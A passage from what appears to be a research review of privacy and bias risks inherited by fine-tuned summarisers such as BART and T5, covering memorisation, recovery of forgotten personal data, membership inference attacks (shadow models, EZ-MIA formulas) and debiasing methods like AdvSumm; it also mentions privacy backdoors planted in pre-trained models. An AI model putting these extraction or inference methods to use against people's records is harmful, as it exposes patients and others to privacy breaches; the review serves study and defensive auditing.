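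Many of the memorised pairs were poor translations. In one, the English is "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" and the German is only *Warum in Peru studieren?*, which omits "Spanish Courses". The model still left out the last two words when Raunak and Menezes changed them to "University Courses" or "Summer Courses". Across all the memorised pairs, changing a word near the end of the English sentence left the German unchanged in 52% of cases, compared with only 8% when they changed the first word.

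This experiment is stronger evidence of memorisation than the initial count. *Warum in Peru studieren?* is a correct translation of "Why study in Peru?", so a model could produce it from the first four words without memorising anything. A model that ignores a change at the end of the sentence is harder to explain without memorisation. Here memorisation makes the system inaccurate even though no private information is involved.

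The model could usually still translate these sentences. When Raunak and Menezes put an exclamation mark at the start of each, it produced a new translation for 339 of the 520, and the new translations scored much higher on an automatic measure (84.0 against 54.6).

The model learned only from translated sentence pairs, so none of this memorisation came from general pre-training. The memorisation could still spread to other systems, because developers often train a small translation model on the output of a larger one. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2025) examines this kind of spread.

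### Personal data that seemed forgotten

Models tend to forget passages from early in training unless those passages appear again, according to research that Xiong and colleagues review. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that seemingly forgotten personal data can come back, so the further training in fine-tuning may not remove it permanently. They tested GPT-2 in three sizes, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-7b, all decoder-only models.

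They induced the forgetting in GPT-2 themselves, by training it on text containing personal data and then on Wikipedia articles until it hardly ever answered correctly when asked for somebody's details. After a little more fine-tuning on a few examples of the same kind of data, it answered correctly far more often about people who weren't in those examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-2.

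| Data requested | Before | After | Could a model guess it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail address (Enron e-mails, all) | 0.11 | 35.19 | Often, from the person's name |
| E-mail address (same e-mails, not at enron.com) | 0.19 | 3.71 | Sometimes |
| Place linked to a person in a court judgment | 0.22 | 6.16 | Sometimes, from the person's name |
| Social security number for a username | 0.06 | 2.08 | No |

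Most Enron employees had addresses made from their names, so a model that learns the pattern can produce many of them without having memorised any. This explains why the rate falls from 35% to under 4% for other addresses. Chen and colleagues report no test on employees whose addresses were never in the training text, which would show how many a model can guess. The social security numbers are better evidence of memorisation because nobody can work them out from a username, although only about 34 of the 1,618 were recovered.

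GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 69.9% of the Enron addresses correctly after fine-tuning, and the same objection applies. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data, so Chen and colleagues relied on other researchers' conclusion that it included the Enron e-mails. LLaMA-2-7b gave none of the addresses correctly, possibly because its developers had tried to exclude sites with a lot of personal information.

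The researchers compared GPT-2's internal representations of names and addresses at each stage. The Wikipedia training had changed the last layer most and left the earlier layers largely unchanged. The further fine-tuning brought the last layer back close to its original state. In this model, at least, forgetting was partly a failure to produce data that the model still held.

If BART and T5 behave similarly, a summariser that never reveals personal details in normal use could still contain them, and anyone able to fine-tune it further might recover some. The Janus results alone don't show that they do, because the decoder in an encoder-decoder also uses a separate input text, and T5 seems to memorise less than GPT-Neo.

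### How direct the evidence is for fine-tuned encoder-decoders

None of these studies contains a clear case of pre-training text leaking through a fine-tuned encoder-decoder. Such a case would require a fine-tuned BART or T5 to reproduce a passage that was in its pre-training data but in neither the fine-tuning data nor the input document, and a similar model that had never seen the passage to fail. Xu and Durrett's examples appear in the input. Zeng and colleagues drew their test passages from the fine-tuning data, and they do not report whether T5 matched the same passages before and after fine-tuning.

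There is stronger evidence that these models expose their fine-tuning data than their pre-training data. T5's rate on patients' messages rose from 1.60% to 8.27% after it trained on them, and the most obvious explanation is that it memorised some of them. The documents a hospital or law firm uses for fine-tuning are therefore the more immediate concern.

Researchers could use existing models to test whether memorised pre-training text survives fine-tuning. They could collect the C4 passages whose gaps the 3-billion-parameter T5 fills correctly, discard those that a model trained on other text also fills correctly, and fine-tune T5 on XSum. Repeating the gap-filling test would show how many passages T5 retained. Searching its summaries of ordinary news articles for the same passages would show whether readers would see them.

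## Telling whether a document was used to train a summariser

Unlike extraction, membership inference doesn't require the model to reproduce any of the document, because the attacker already has it. Learning that the document was in the training data can still reveal something private. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a summariser on radiology reports from patients in a cancer trial. An insurer with a copy of one woman's report, which does not mention the trial, could use membership inference to find out that she took part.

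In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Hisamoto, Post and Duh (2019) suggest three legitimate uses for the same test. A supplier of translated text could check whether a company had broken the terms of its licence. Competition organisers could check whether an entrant had trained on the test set. A translation service could attack its own models to check that one customer's documents had not ended up in another customer's system.

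### A weak signal in translation

Hisamoto and colleagues attacked a German-to-English encoder-decoder they had trained from random weights on about ten million sentence pairs. Their attacker submits a German sentence, receives the model's English translation and compares it with the human one. A close match might mean the model trained on that pair, or just that it translates well.

To learn to tell training sentences from others, the attacker trains shadow models, imitations of the target built from the attacker's own data. The attacker knows which sentences each shadow model trained on, so they can train a classifier to recognise those sentences by how closely the model's output matches the human translation. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target. On single sentences, five types of classifier were right between 49.9% and 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

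The researchers then tested groups of 500 sentences, each taken entirely from the training data or entirely from outside it. On the attacker's own models, the classifiers were right about 62% to 70% of the time. On the target, they at first labelled almost every group as training data, because the target translated better than the shadow models. Once the researchers corrected for this difference, two of the five classifiers reached 59% and 61%. There were only 100 test groups, so the better classifier got 61 right, while guessing would get about 50 right, give or take 5. Because this was the best result from five classifiers, it is weak evidence of a leak.

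The classifiers did much better on kinds of text that were absent from the training data. One correctly labelled 94% of sentences from the Koran as unseen. However, scripture reads very differently from the parliamentary debates and news in the training data, so the classifier may have detected the difference in style rather than whether the model had trained on those sentences. The same problem later undermined many tests of larger models.

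### Attacking BART and Flan-T5 summarisers

Tang, Lueck and colleagues had more success with summarisation in *Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned the base-size versions of BART and Flan-T5 on CNN/DailyMail, SAMSum and MIMIC-CXR. SAMSum contains chat conversations that linguists invented and other linguists summarised. MIMIC-CXR contains radiology reports, from which the model has to write the radiologist's conclusion.

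The attacker has a separate share of the same dataset, trains one shadow summariser on half of it and leaves the other half unused. The first signal is how similar the model's summary is to the reference summary. The two tend to be more alike for training documents, because fine-tuning pushes the model's summary towards the reference. Tang and colleagues measured this with three ROUGE scores and a comparison of sentence embeddings. They also tried the model's confidence in its own summary, but this was useless, perhaps because beam search almost always returns a summary with high confidence.

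The second signal is stability. The attacker makes several slightly altered copies of the document, for instance by swapping two sentences or replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms, and has the model summarise each. Summaries of training documents changed less. If *s* is the reference summary, $\hat{s}$ the model's summary of the original and $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_n$ its summaries of the altered copies, the classifier receives

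$$\text{sim}(\hat{s}, s),\ \text{sim}(\hat{s}_1, s),\ \dots,\ \text{sim}(\hat{s}_n, s)$$

An attacker may have a patient's report without the reference summary. In that case the model's own summary can take its place, which leaves

$$\text{sim}(\hat{s}_1, \hat{s}),\ \dots,\ \text{sim}(\hat{s}_n, \hat{s})$$

Even this version needs more than one document, because the attacker still has to train a shadow summariser on similar documents with summaries.

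One measure of an attack's success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from outside the training set. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC is an average, it can hide a serious leak. Tang and colleagues compare two attackers with the same overall accuracy. One is always right about 1% of the documents and guesses the rest, while the other is right 50.5% of the time on every document. Only the first can be certain about any of the documents.

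They therefore also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This is the share of training documents correctly flagged when the threshold is set so that only one outside document in a thousand is wrongly flagged. Random guessing would flag 0.1% of the training documents. The table gives the AUC followed by this rate, both measured with a small neural network as the classifier and sentence swapping to alter the documents.

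| Summariser and dataset | Similarity to reference | Similarity and stability | Document only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, SAMSum | 0.66 / 2.15% | 0.67 / 2.49% | 0.57 / 1.97% |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.56 / 1.17% | 0.56 / 1.36% | 0.53 / 1.07% |
| BART, MIMIC | 0.71 / 3.05% | 0.71 / 3.57% | 0.60 / 2.67% |
| Flan-T5, SAMSum | 0.67 / 2.13% | 0.68 / 3.71% | 0.57 / 2.08% |
| Flan-T5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.56 / 1.17% | 0.58 / 2.04% | 0.54 / 1.21% |
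| Flan-T5, MIMIC | 0.72 / 3.18% | 0.74 / 3.88% | 0.63 / 2.77% |

The radiology reports leak most. Without the reference summary, the AUC is considerably lower, but the strict rate hardly changes, falling from 3.05% to 2.67% for BART on MIMIC. Apparently a small group of documents leaves such a strong trace that they can be identified with or without the summary.

The SAMSum rates are rough, although Tang and colleagues averaged them over five runs. The test had only 1,000 conversations from outside the training set, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a single false alarm.

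### Training time, dataset size and architecture

The attack's AUC rose the longer the summarisers trained on SAMSum. Developers often stop training when ROUGE on a validation set peaks, which for BART was after five epochs (passes through the data). By then the attack already worked well. Stopping after three epochs would have weakened it substantially with little loss in ROUGE, but a developer could hardly know this without running the attack.

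More training data reduced the leak. As Tang and colleagues increased the share of SAMSum or CNN/DailyMail used for training from 10% to 100%, the attack's AUC fell steadily, probably because the model overfits less with more examples. But dataset size is not the only factor, since the MIMIC summariser leaked more than the SAMSum one despite training on almost six times as many documents. The documents the attack found at the strict threshold had shorter reference summaries than average, which may be part of the reason, but the researchers could not predict which documents a model would expose.

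The attacker does not need to know which model they are attacking. The attack was strongest when the shadow model had the same architecture as the target, but it still worked when they differed, for example with a BART shadow model and a PEGASUS or Flan-T5 target. The gap in ROUGE scores between training documents and other documents looks similar in BART and Flan-T5. Tang and colleagues tried two defences, which weakened the attack but made the summaries worse.

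### From a balanced test to a real search

On MIMIC, the similarity attack on BART found 305 of 10,000 training reports and raised 10 false alarms among 10,000 outside reports. About 97% of the reports it flagged were therefore in the training data. This depends on half of the candidates being members. If π is the share of members among the candidates, the chance that a flagged document is a member is

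$$\frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose an attacker has a million reports, of which 1% were in the training data. The attack would flag about 305 of the 10,000 members and 990 of the 990,000 others, so only about 24% of the flagged reports would be members.

That is still a large increase from 1%, and a flag matters most when the attacker already has a suspicion. An insurer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient was in the dataset would be 97% sure after a flag. The attacker learns almost nothing from the lack of a flag, which in the million-report example lowers the chance of membership from 1% to 0.97%.

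The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the threshold that gives 0.1% false positives. In practice, the attacker would have to estimate it from the shadow model, and Hisamoto and colleagues' results for groups of sentences show that such estimates can be badly wrong when the target model is better than the shadow models.

The figure of 305 is also in doubt because the published sizes of the MIMIC subsets add up to 15,000 more reports than the dataset contains. The sizes would match the dataset's total exactly if the attacker had 10,000 reports instead of 20,000 and the test used 5,000 outside reports instead of 10,000. In that case, the detection rates could still be right, but the false-positive rate would depend on five reports.

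### Fine-tuning data and pre-training data

All of this leakage comes from the fine-tuning data. Members and non-members came from the same datasets, so BART was presumably as likely to have seen one as the other in pre-training, and the attack therefore detects what fine-tuning added. A hospital that fine-tunes BART is responsible for this leakage, rather than Facebook, which pre-trained the model, and starting from a cleaner pre-trained model would not prevent it.

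Membership in the pre-training data is much harder to detect, although many published attacks seemed to manage it. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers had to guess which texts a model had seen. One popular benchmark, *WikiMIA*, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles written since the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that learned to tell the old articles from the new ones just by counting words, without using the model under test. It found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack proposed on the benchmark.

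*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes other ways member and non-member documents can differ. Researchers may collect the non-members by a slightly different procedure, or match the two groups on average but leave unusual documents easy to tell apart. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership attacks on large language models, reports strong differences of this kind in all six datasets it covers, each of which researchers assembled after the model's release.

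Removing duplicates can cause the same problem. Suppose a rare document appears twice. If both copies fall in the training set, the developer removes one. If both fall in the validation set, they both stay when the developer compares that set only with the training data. Repeated documents are then more common among the non-members, and a classifier can use this difference to tell them from members.

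Wang and colleagues avoid these problems by using copies of a model saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the training text, so the text used just after a copy is saved is the same kind as the text used before, but the copy has not seen it yet. Classifiers without access to the model scored an AUC of about 0.5 at telling the two apart, as they should. Six published attacks on Pythia, a family of decoder-only models, also scored about 0.5 at every size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

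Attacks have worked slightly better on other models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a decoder-only family with fully public training data. The best reached an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical text was far easier to detect than any other kind, and an attack's AUC could vary by as much as 0.42 depending on the kind of text.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for the weak results. A model usually sees each pre-training document once among a vast number of others, so a single document may leave little trace. Members and non-members also share many phrases, which blurs what membership means. If a news report is outside the training data but most of its sentences are inside, neither "member" nor "non-member" is quite right. Fine-tuning usually involves a small dataset and several passes,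 so it leaves a clearer trace.

However, Wang and colleagues point to a recent attack that does succeed on pre-training data, although it requires pre-training many additional models for comparison. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can still leak its pre-training data after fine-tuning. The attacker can query only the fine-tuned model, and uses its predictions on the new task to infer whether a given example was in the pre-training data. The attack worked on both image and language tasks, in some cases even after fine-tuning with differential privacy, which protects only the fine-tuning examples. This is the closest evidence in membership research to inherited leakage, but it does not show how much a BART summariser would reveal about BART's pre-training text.

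Tang and colleagues' attack is less vulnerable to the design flaws than the Wikipedia benchmark is. The attacker splits their own documents at random before training the shadow model, so the classifier has no systematic difference in date or style to learn from.

Even a good membership inference attack may not prove that a document was used in training. Suppose a patient suspects that a hospital used her report without permission, and the summariser gives it a high membership score. To interpret the score, she needs the attack's false-positive rate on similar reports that the hospital did not use. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that an outsider has no sound way to collect such a sample, so no attack can prove that her report was used. The hospital can easily create one by setting aside some reports at random before training.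 Membership tests are therefore better suited to a developer's own audit than to a lawsuit.

### How the pre-trained starting point changes the risk

The pre-trained model can make the fine-tuning data easier to attack, even if it was not trained on private text. Some documents are easy for any model to predict, which makes them look like training data when they are not. If the pre-trained model is public, an attacker can correct for this by comparing its predictions with those of the fine-tuned model. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) found that this comparison consistently strengthened attacks on decoder-only models, and that using other models for the comparison worked less well.

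Pre-training also makes it practical to fine-tune on small datasets, which leak the most. A clinic with only a few thousand reports, for example, could not train a summariser from random weights. In this sense pre-training creates part of the risk, although the text at risk comes from the clinic's own reports.

*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can tamper with a pre-trained model so that, once a developer fine-tunes it, it leaks far more of the developer's data than usual. Anyone can upload a model to a public website, so developers should check where a pre-trained model came from.

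A document that was in the pre-training data but not in the fine-tuning data might be mistaken for a fine-tuning member. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, replaced some non-members with passages from a Pythia model's pre-training text, and their attack became only slightly less accurate. But the passages came from Wikipedia, and the fine-tuning data consisted of medical conversations. Pre-training documents that resembled the fine-tuning data might cause more false alarms.

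### Stronger attacks on decoder-only models

Lu and colleagues' main experiments include the nearest modern equivalent of Tang and colleagues' test, using decoder-only models fine-tuned to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. Their attack places a hint before the article, such as a partly masked copy of the reference summary, and measures how much more probable the reference summary becomes. The increase is small if the model was trained on that article and summary.

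The attack reached an AUC of 0.965 against the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, compared with 0.56 against BART on the same dataset. It found 51.8% of the articles used in training at a false-positive rate of 1%. A classifier given only the text scored 0.502, so a difference between the articles used in training and the others does not explain the result.

Part of the gap may come from what the attacker can see. An attack that only checked the probability Llama assigned to the reference summary had an AUC of 0.929, whereas Tang and colleagues' attacker saw only BART's confidence in its own summary. If a hospital published its fine-tuned BART, an attacker could calculate the probability of the reference summary, and the BART figures might then understate the risk. Access doesn't explain the whole gap, because a version of Lu and colleagues' attack that used only the model's written output still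 scored 0.935. Llama is also a much larger model, and the two teams trained their models differently.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, introduced a simpler attack called EZ-MIA. It needs the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to each token of a document, and the same probabilities from the pre-trained model. For the token $x_t$ at position *t*, the change is

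$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{pre-trained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The attack uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. It adds up the increases at those positions and divides them by the total of the decreases:

$$\text{EZ} = \frac{\sum_{t\,:\,\delta_t>0} \delta_t}{\sum_{t\,:\,\delta_t<0} |\delta_t|}$$

If three wrong guesses have changes of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.3, the score is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. A high score suggests that the model trained on the document.

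Wrong guesses are informative because training changes the model most where it was most wrong. Each step raises the score of the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it, so the increase is 9.5 times as large at *p* = 0.05 as at *p* = 0.9. Only documents in the training data (members) receive this increase directly. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the correct token had moved up the ranking at 69% of the wrong guesses in members and 52% in non-members. Where the model guessed correctly, the figures were 32% and 28%.

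Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. They found that the clearest signals came from tokens that fine-tuning had made harder to predict, because the loss was smaller in training documents. Averaging over a whole document obscures these signals, because fine-tuning also greatly improves predictions of common technical terms, whether or not the document was used in training. Their attack compares the two models over many short stretches of text and counts how often the fine-tuned one does better. Across eleven datasets, it identified 14.6% of training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

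### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Ilić and colleagues used EZ-MIA to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on XSum articles. The table shows the percentage of training articles EZ-MIA identified at two false-positive rates.

| Model | Adaptation | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | Full fine-tuning | 82.6 | 33.1 |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | LoRA | 1.5 | 0.1 |
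| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Full fine-tuning | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Full fine-tuning | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | LoRA | 17.6 | 4.3 |

The paper's headline comparison for GPT-2, 82.6% against 1.5%, uses a false-positive rate of 1%. Tang and colleagues' rates are for 0.1%, where EZ-MIA finds 33.1% of members. In a search of a million candidates that included 10,000 members, a 1% false-positive rate would flag 8,260 members and 9,900 non-members, so most of the flags would be wrong. A 0.1% rate would flag 3,310 members and 990 non-members.

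For the small GPT-2 with LoRA, EZ-MIA is barely better than guessing. This rules out the usual design flaw, an obvious difference between the two groups of articles, as the explanation for the 82.6%. Such a difference should have let the attack find members in the LoRA model too.

None of these models was a summariser. Ilić and colleagues cut the XSum articles into blocks of 128 tokens and trained the models to continue them, so the results show how much a decoder-only model reveals about text it learned to predict word by word. When BART is fine-tuned for summarisation, it learns to predict only the summary, so it might retain less of the article.

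The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of LoRA. Both methods ran for three epochs at the same learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Engineers usually choose a higher rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so the LoRA models may have learned less. The paper doesn't report whether the two versions were equally good at predicting new articles, and it covers only one LoRA setting.

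*SOFT* (2025) describes a fairer comparison on Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. LoRA still leaked less when it was trained for longer, until it performed as well as full fine-tuning. The advantage therefore seems real, but the 55-fold reduction for the small GPT-2 does not reliably show how large it is. In Ilić and colleagues' own results, the reduction at 1% false positives is only about sixfold for Llama 2.

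LoRA does not make the training data safe either. Ran and colleagues attacked Llama 2 models that had been trained with LoRA, using training settings chosen to avoid overfitting, and reached an AUC of 0.775 on medical exam questions. When Lu and colleagues increased the width of the LoRA matrices from 32 to 64, their attacks generally became more accurate. A hospital that chose LoRA to save memory would probably expose fewer reports than with full fine-tuning, but it would have to attack its own summariser to find out how many were exposed.

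## Reducing inherited bias: pre-training, fine-tuning and prompts

Developers can act against inherited bias before, during or after fine-tuning. A remedy may remove the biased association from the model or only make it less likely to reach the output. A hidden association can reappear with new training data or a different kind of input, and it is easy to mistake hiding for removal. Embedding debiasing, for example, lowered the bias scores of pre-trained models, but Steed and colleagues found that it hardly changed the classifiers built from them.

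### Pre-training on nonsense

BART's summaries contained fewer false nationalities when only adapters or the last layer were trained, but these errors were still most common for Asian names. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that evening out the errors may require changing pre-training. The most radical change would be to pre-train on text that mentions no people.

Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, tried this with the small version of T5. They invented 5,000 three-letter words (aaa, baa, caa and so on) and strung them together at random into sentences of 5 to 15 words. A program then summarised each nonsense document using simple operations, such as copying the sentence that contains a keyword or cutting a sentence off at a marker. They pre-trained the model on 100,000 of these document-summary pairs, then fine-tuned it on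 real summaries. The table compares its ROUGE-1 scores with those of three other versions of the same model.

| Pre-training | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Film reviews | Basketball reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 9.86 | 15.49 | 10.17 | 4.02 |
| Nonsense | 35.23 | 20.36 | 15.72 | 39.10 |
| Wikipedia, same operations | 34.06 | 22.27 | 19.16 | 38.57 |
| Ordinary T5 | 39.38 | 29.18 | 24.73 | 37.50 |

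Krishna and colleagues report that, on datasets with long summaries, pre-training on nonsense gives 95% of the benefit of ordinary pre-training, compared with 37% on datasets with short summaries. The 95% averages 105% for the basketball reports and 86% for CNN/DailyMail. Even the 86% overstates how well the method works, because using an article's first three sentences as its summary scores 40.42 on CNN/DailyMail, higher than either T5 model. Both models were fairly weak because the researchers fine-tuned them on only 10,000 news articles.

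The model seems to learn mainly how to copy from pre-training on nonsense. When it was pre-trained to reproduce a whole document, including a hidden stretch, it scored 34.50 on CNN/DailyMail. When it was pre-trained to write only the hidden words, which were random and therefore unpredictable, it scored 10.15, about the same as with no pre-training. This explains the poor result on XSum, whose summaries reword the article. Pre-training on nonsense therefore works best for summarisers that copy, which already produce the fewest false nationalities.

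A model pre-trained on nonsense has no stereotypes to pass on, but it can still learn them from the task data, as Steed and colleagues' classifier did after being initialised with random weights. Krishna and colleagues did not measure bias in their nonsense-trained model, but it would be a useful control for the name-swap test, because any false nationalities it produced after fine-tuning on XSum would have to come from XSum.

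Later work has mostly kept the web text. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used artificial data, such as sorted lists and balanced brackets, as a short warm-up for decoder-only models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With the warm-up, a model needed only 55% as much text from C4 to predict words equally well. It would therefore see a smaller amount of biased text, but a stereotype found throughout the collection would still appear in the remaining 55%. *Logic Before Language* (2026) notes that earlier studies of this kind judged their models mainly by prediction and accuracy, often at small scale. It is still unclear whether such a warm-up changes what a model associates with names or genders.

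### Debiasing on one task before training on another

A less drastic approach keeps the pre-trained model and adds a debiasing stage before the final fine-tuning. If the effect lasted, one team could do this work for everyone who later uses the model. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) tested this on RoBERTa, an encoder-only model. They trained it on one task with a debiasing method, discarded its output layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without further debiasing.

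For hate speech, the debiasing method penalises the model for relying on words such as "Muslim". If $\phi(w,x)$ is the change in the prediction for text *x* when word *w* is removed, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training error, the model minimises

$$\ell + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w,x)^2$$

over a list of such words, with α setting the strength of the penalty. Suppose a classifier gives "I am a Muslim" a 30% probability of being hateful, and 5% without the last word. Then φ is 0.25, and the penalty pushes it towards zero. For gender, the researchers used adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to work out the person's gender from the encoder's output and the encoder learns to prevent it. For dialect they tried both methods.

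The table compares four ways of training the final classifier, and lower values are fairer in every row. The hate-speech scores are the sum of the absolute differences between the false-alarm rate for each group's name and the overall rate. The dialect row gives the percentage of tweets in African-American English that the classifier wrongly flags. The last row gives the gap in accuracy score between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

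| Final dataset (earlier task) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Earlier task, no debiasing | Earlier task, debiased | Debiased on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts (other Gab posts) | 21.50 | 17.67 | 10.02 | 4.82 |
| Gab posts (Stormfront posts) | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 | 4.20 |
| Stormfront posts (Gab posts) | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 | 3.80 |
| Toxic tweets (other toxic tweets) | 21.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
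| Pronouns (occupations) | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 | not tested |

Debiasing carried over, most clearly when both stages used posts from the same collection. Between different collections, much of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the debiasing. Training on Stormfront posts without debiasing lowered the score for Gab posts from 20.01 to 14.00. Debiasing lowered it by a further 1.77, less than the standard deviation between runs (3.3). Debiasing on the final task worked far better for hate speech, but not for dialect.

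The gender result was the weakest. Initial training on occupations made the pronoun classifier more biased than ordinary fine-tuning did, and debiasing reversed only part of the increase. This roughly matches Steed and colleagues' results, in which the pre-trained model mattered for toxicity but hardly at all for occupations.

Jin and colleagues tried freezing the encoder, which might make the effect last better by preventing later training from changing it. Bias fell in only one of three tests, and accuracy fell in all three. In the dialect test, the share of harmless tweets that the classifier accepted dropped from 81% to 65%. The researchers suggest that a classifier with less freedom to learn relies more on simple but misleading clues.

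They also looked at why the effect of debiasing lasts. The debiased model gave little weight to the groups' names, and further training did little to change this. A strongly skewed dataset could still restore the association, so teams that start from a debiased model still have to test their own system, as the researchers acknowledge.

### AdvSumm: training on the worst nearby input

Gupta and colleagues introduced AdvSumm for encoder-decoder summarisers. It works during fine-tuning and needs no list of names or sensitive words. It is based on the idea that a summariser should not describe a person differently because of a small change in the input, such as a different name. Unlike words, the numbers that the encoder passes to the decoder can change by small amounts.

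In each training step, the encoder first turns the article into lists of numbers, $e_x$. The decoder uses them to predict the reference summary *y*, and the program calculates the loss *L*, which is high when the reference is improbable. It then works out, for every number in $e_x$, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It moves each number by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises it:

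$$e'_x = e_x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_x}\right)$$

The function sgn keeps only the sign, +1 or −1. If three of the numbers are 0.42, −0.17 and 0.80, the signs are +, − and +, and ε is 0.01, the numbers become 0.43, −0.18 and 0.81. Finally, the program updates both the encoder and the decoder to make the decoder more likely to produce the same reference summary from the shifted numbers. The model thus trains on a slightly corrupted version of each article, chosen to be about as unhelpful as a change of that size can be.

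Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned BART and Flan-T5 on XSum with and without this step. They also tried back-translation, which doubles the training data by adding a paraphrase of each article, made by translating it into German and back. The table shows the percentage of summaries with a false nationality.

| Summariser | ROUGE-1 | Asian names | European names | All names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 43.45 | 13.41 | 7.55 | 5.61 |
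| BART with back-translation | 41.91 | 8.69 | 4.75 | 3.96 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 40.02 | 4.42 | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| Flan-T5 | 39.99 | 2.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 37.86 | 2.33 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

AdvSumm removed more than two thirds of BART's false nationalities but lowered ROUGE-1 by 3.4 points. As with last-layer training, the rate of false nationalities fell further for European names than for Asian ones, so the relative gap widened from 1.8 times to 2.3 times. A few combinations got slightly worse, including British biographies with Japanese names.

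AdvSumm lowered Flan-T5's ROUGE-1 by 2.1 points and barely reduced its error rate, from 0.76% to 0.72%. Across the 71,763 biographies in the test, that is a difference of about 28 summaries, which chance could easily produce. Flan-T5 without AdvSumm also made fewer than half as many errors as BART with it, at the same ROUGE-1. On these figures, a developer worried about nationalities would do better to change the model than the training method. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's instruction training helped, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

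### Why BART started from a lower rate

The untreated BART's rate of 5.61% is less than half of Ladhak and colleagues' 12.87%, even though Gupta and colleagues counted more kinds of error. The most likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues trained their own BART instead of downloading a finished one. Their model scored 43.45 on XSum, against 45.14 for the original BART, so it may have learned less of XSum's tendency to add unsupported facts.

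AdvSumm's benefit might therefore differ on a BART model that starts at 12.87%. Running the downloaded and new models through the same test with the same settings would show how much of the gap comes from training.

### Does AdvSumm just make BART copy more?

Summarisers produce fewer false nationalities when they copy more from the article, so part of AdvSumm's gain could come from copying. Gupta and colleagues do not report density, which measures copying. The drop in ROUGE-1 fits this explanation, because copied sentences match XSum's reworded summaries poorly and last-layer training also showed lower ROUGE and fewer errors alongside more copying.

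The method could also reduce copying. Because it corrupts what the decoder receives from the article, it might train the decoder to rely less on the article and more on its learned patterns. In one published example, an AdvSumm summary of a church shooting still adds a detail missing from the source, that the gunman wounded three others.

A third possibility is that the summaries mention nationality less often, which would reduce errors about it but also tell the reader less. Publishing the density and the percentage of summaries that give the correct nationality would help distinguish these explanations.

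It is also unclear whether AdvSumm removes the association or only suppresses it. Researchers could check by repeating Ladhak and colleagues' fill-in test of names and countries on BART after each kind of fine-tuning. If the answers stayed the same while the errors fell, the association would still be in the model but the summariser would be relying more on the article, which would be enough for nationalities.

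### Political framing and the strength of the shift

Gupta and colleagues also tested AdvSumm on political framing, meaning the choice of words that tilts a report towards one side. Each group in their dataset contains a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article on the same event, along with a neutral summary. There are 2,453 groups for training and 307 for testing. To measure framing, they looked up each word of a generated summary in a dictionary that rates how emotionally stirring words are, and added up the ratings of the positive and negative words.

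AdvSumm lowered BART's framing score from 2.09 to 0.92 and Flan-T5's from 3.26 to 0.84. ROUGE-1 fell by about three points for BART and nearly four for Flan-T5. Back-translation, which had helped with nationalities, slightly worsened BART's framing score, to 2.17.

The table shows how the results for Flan-T5 change with ε.

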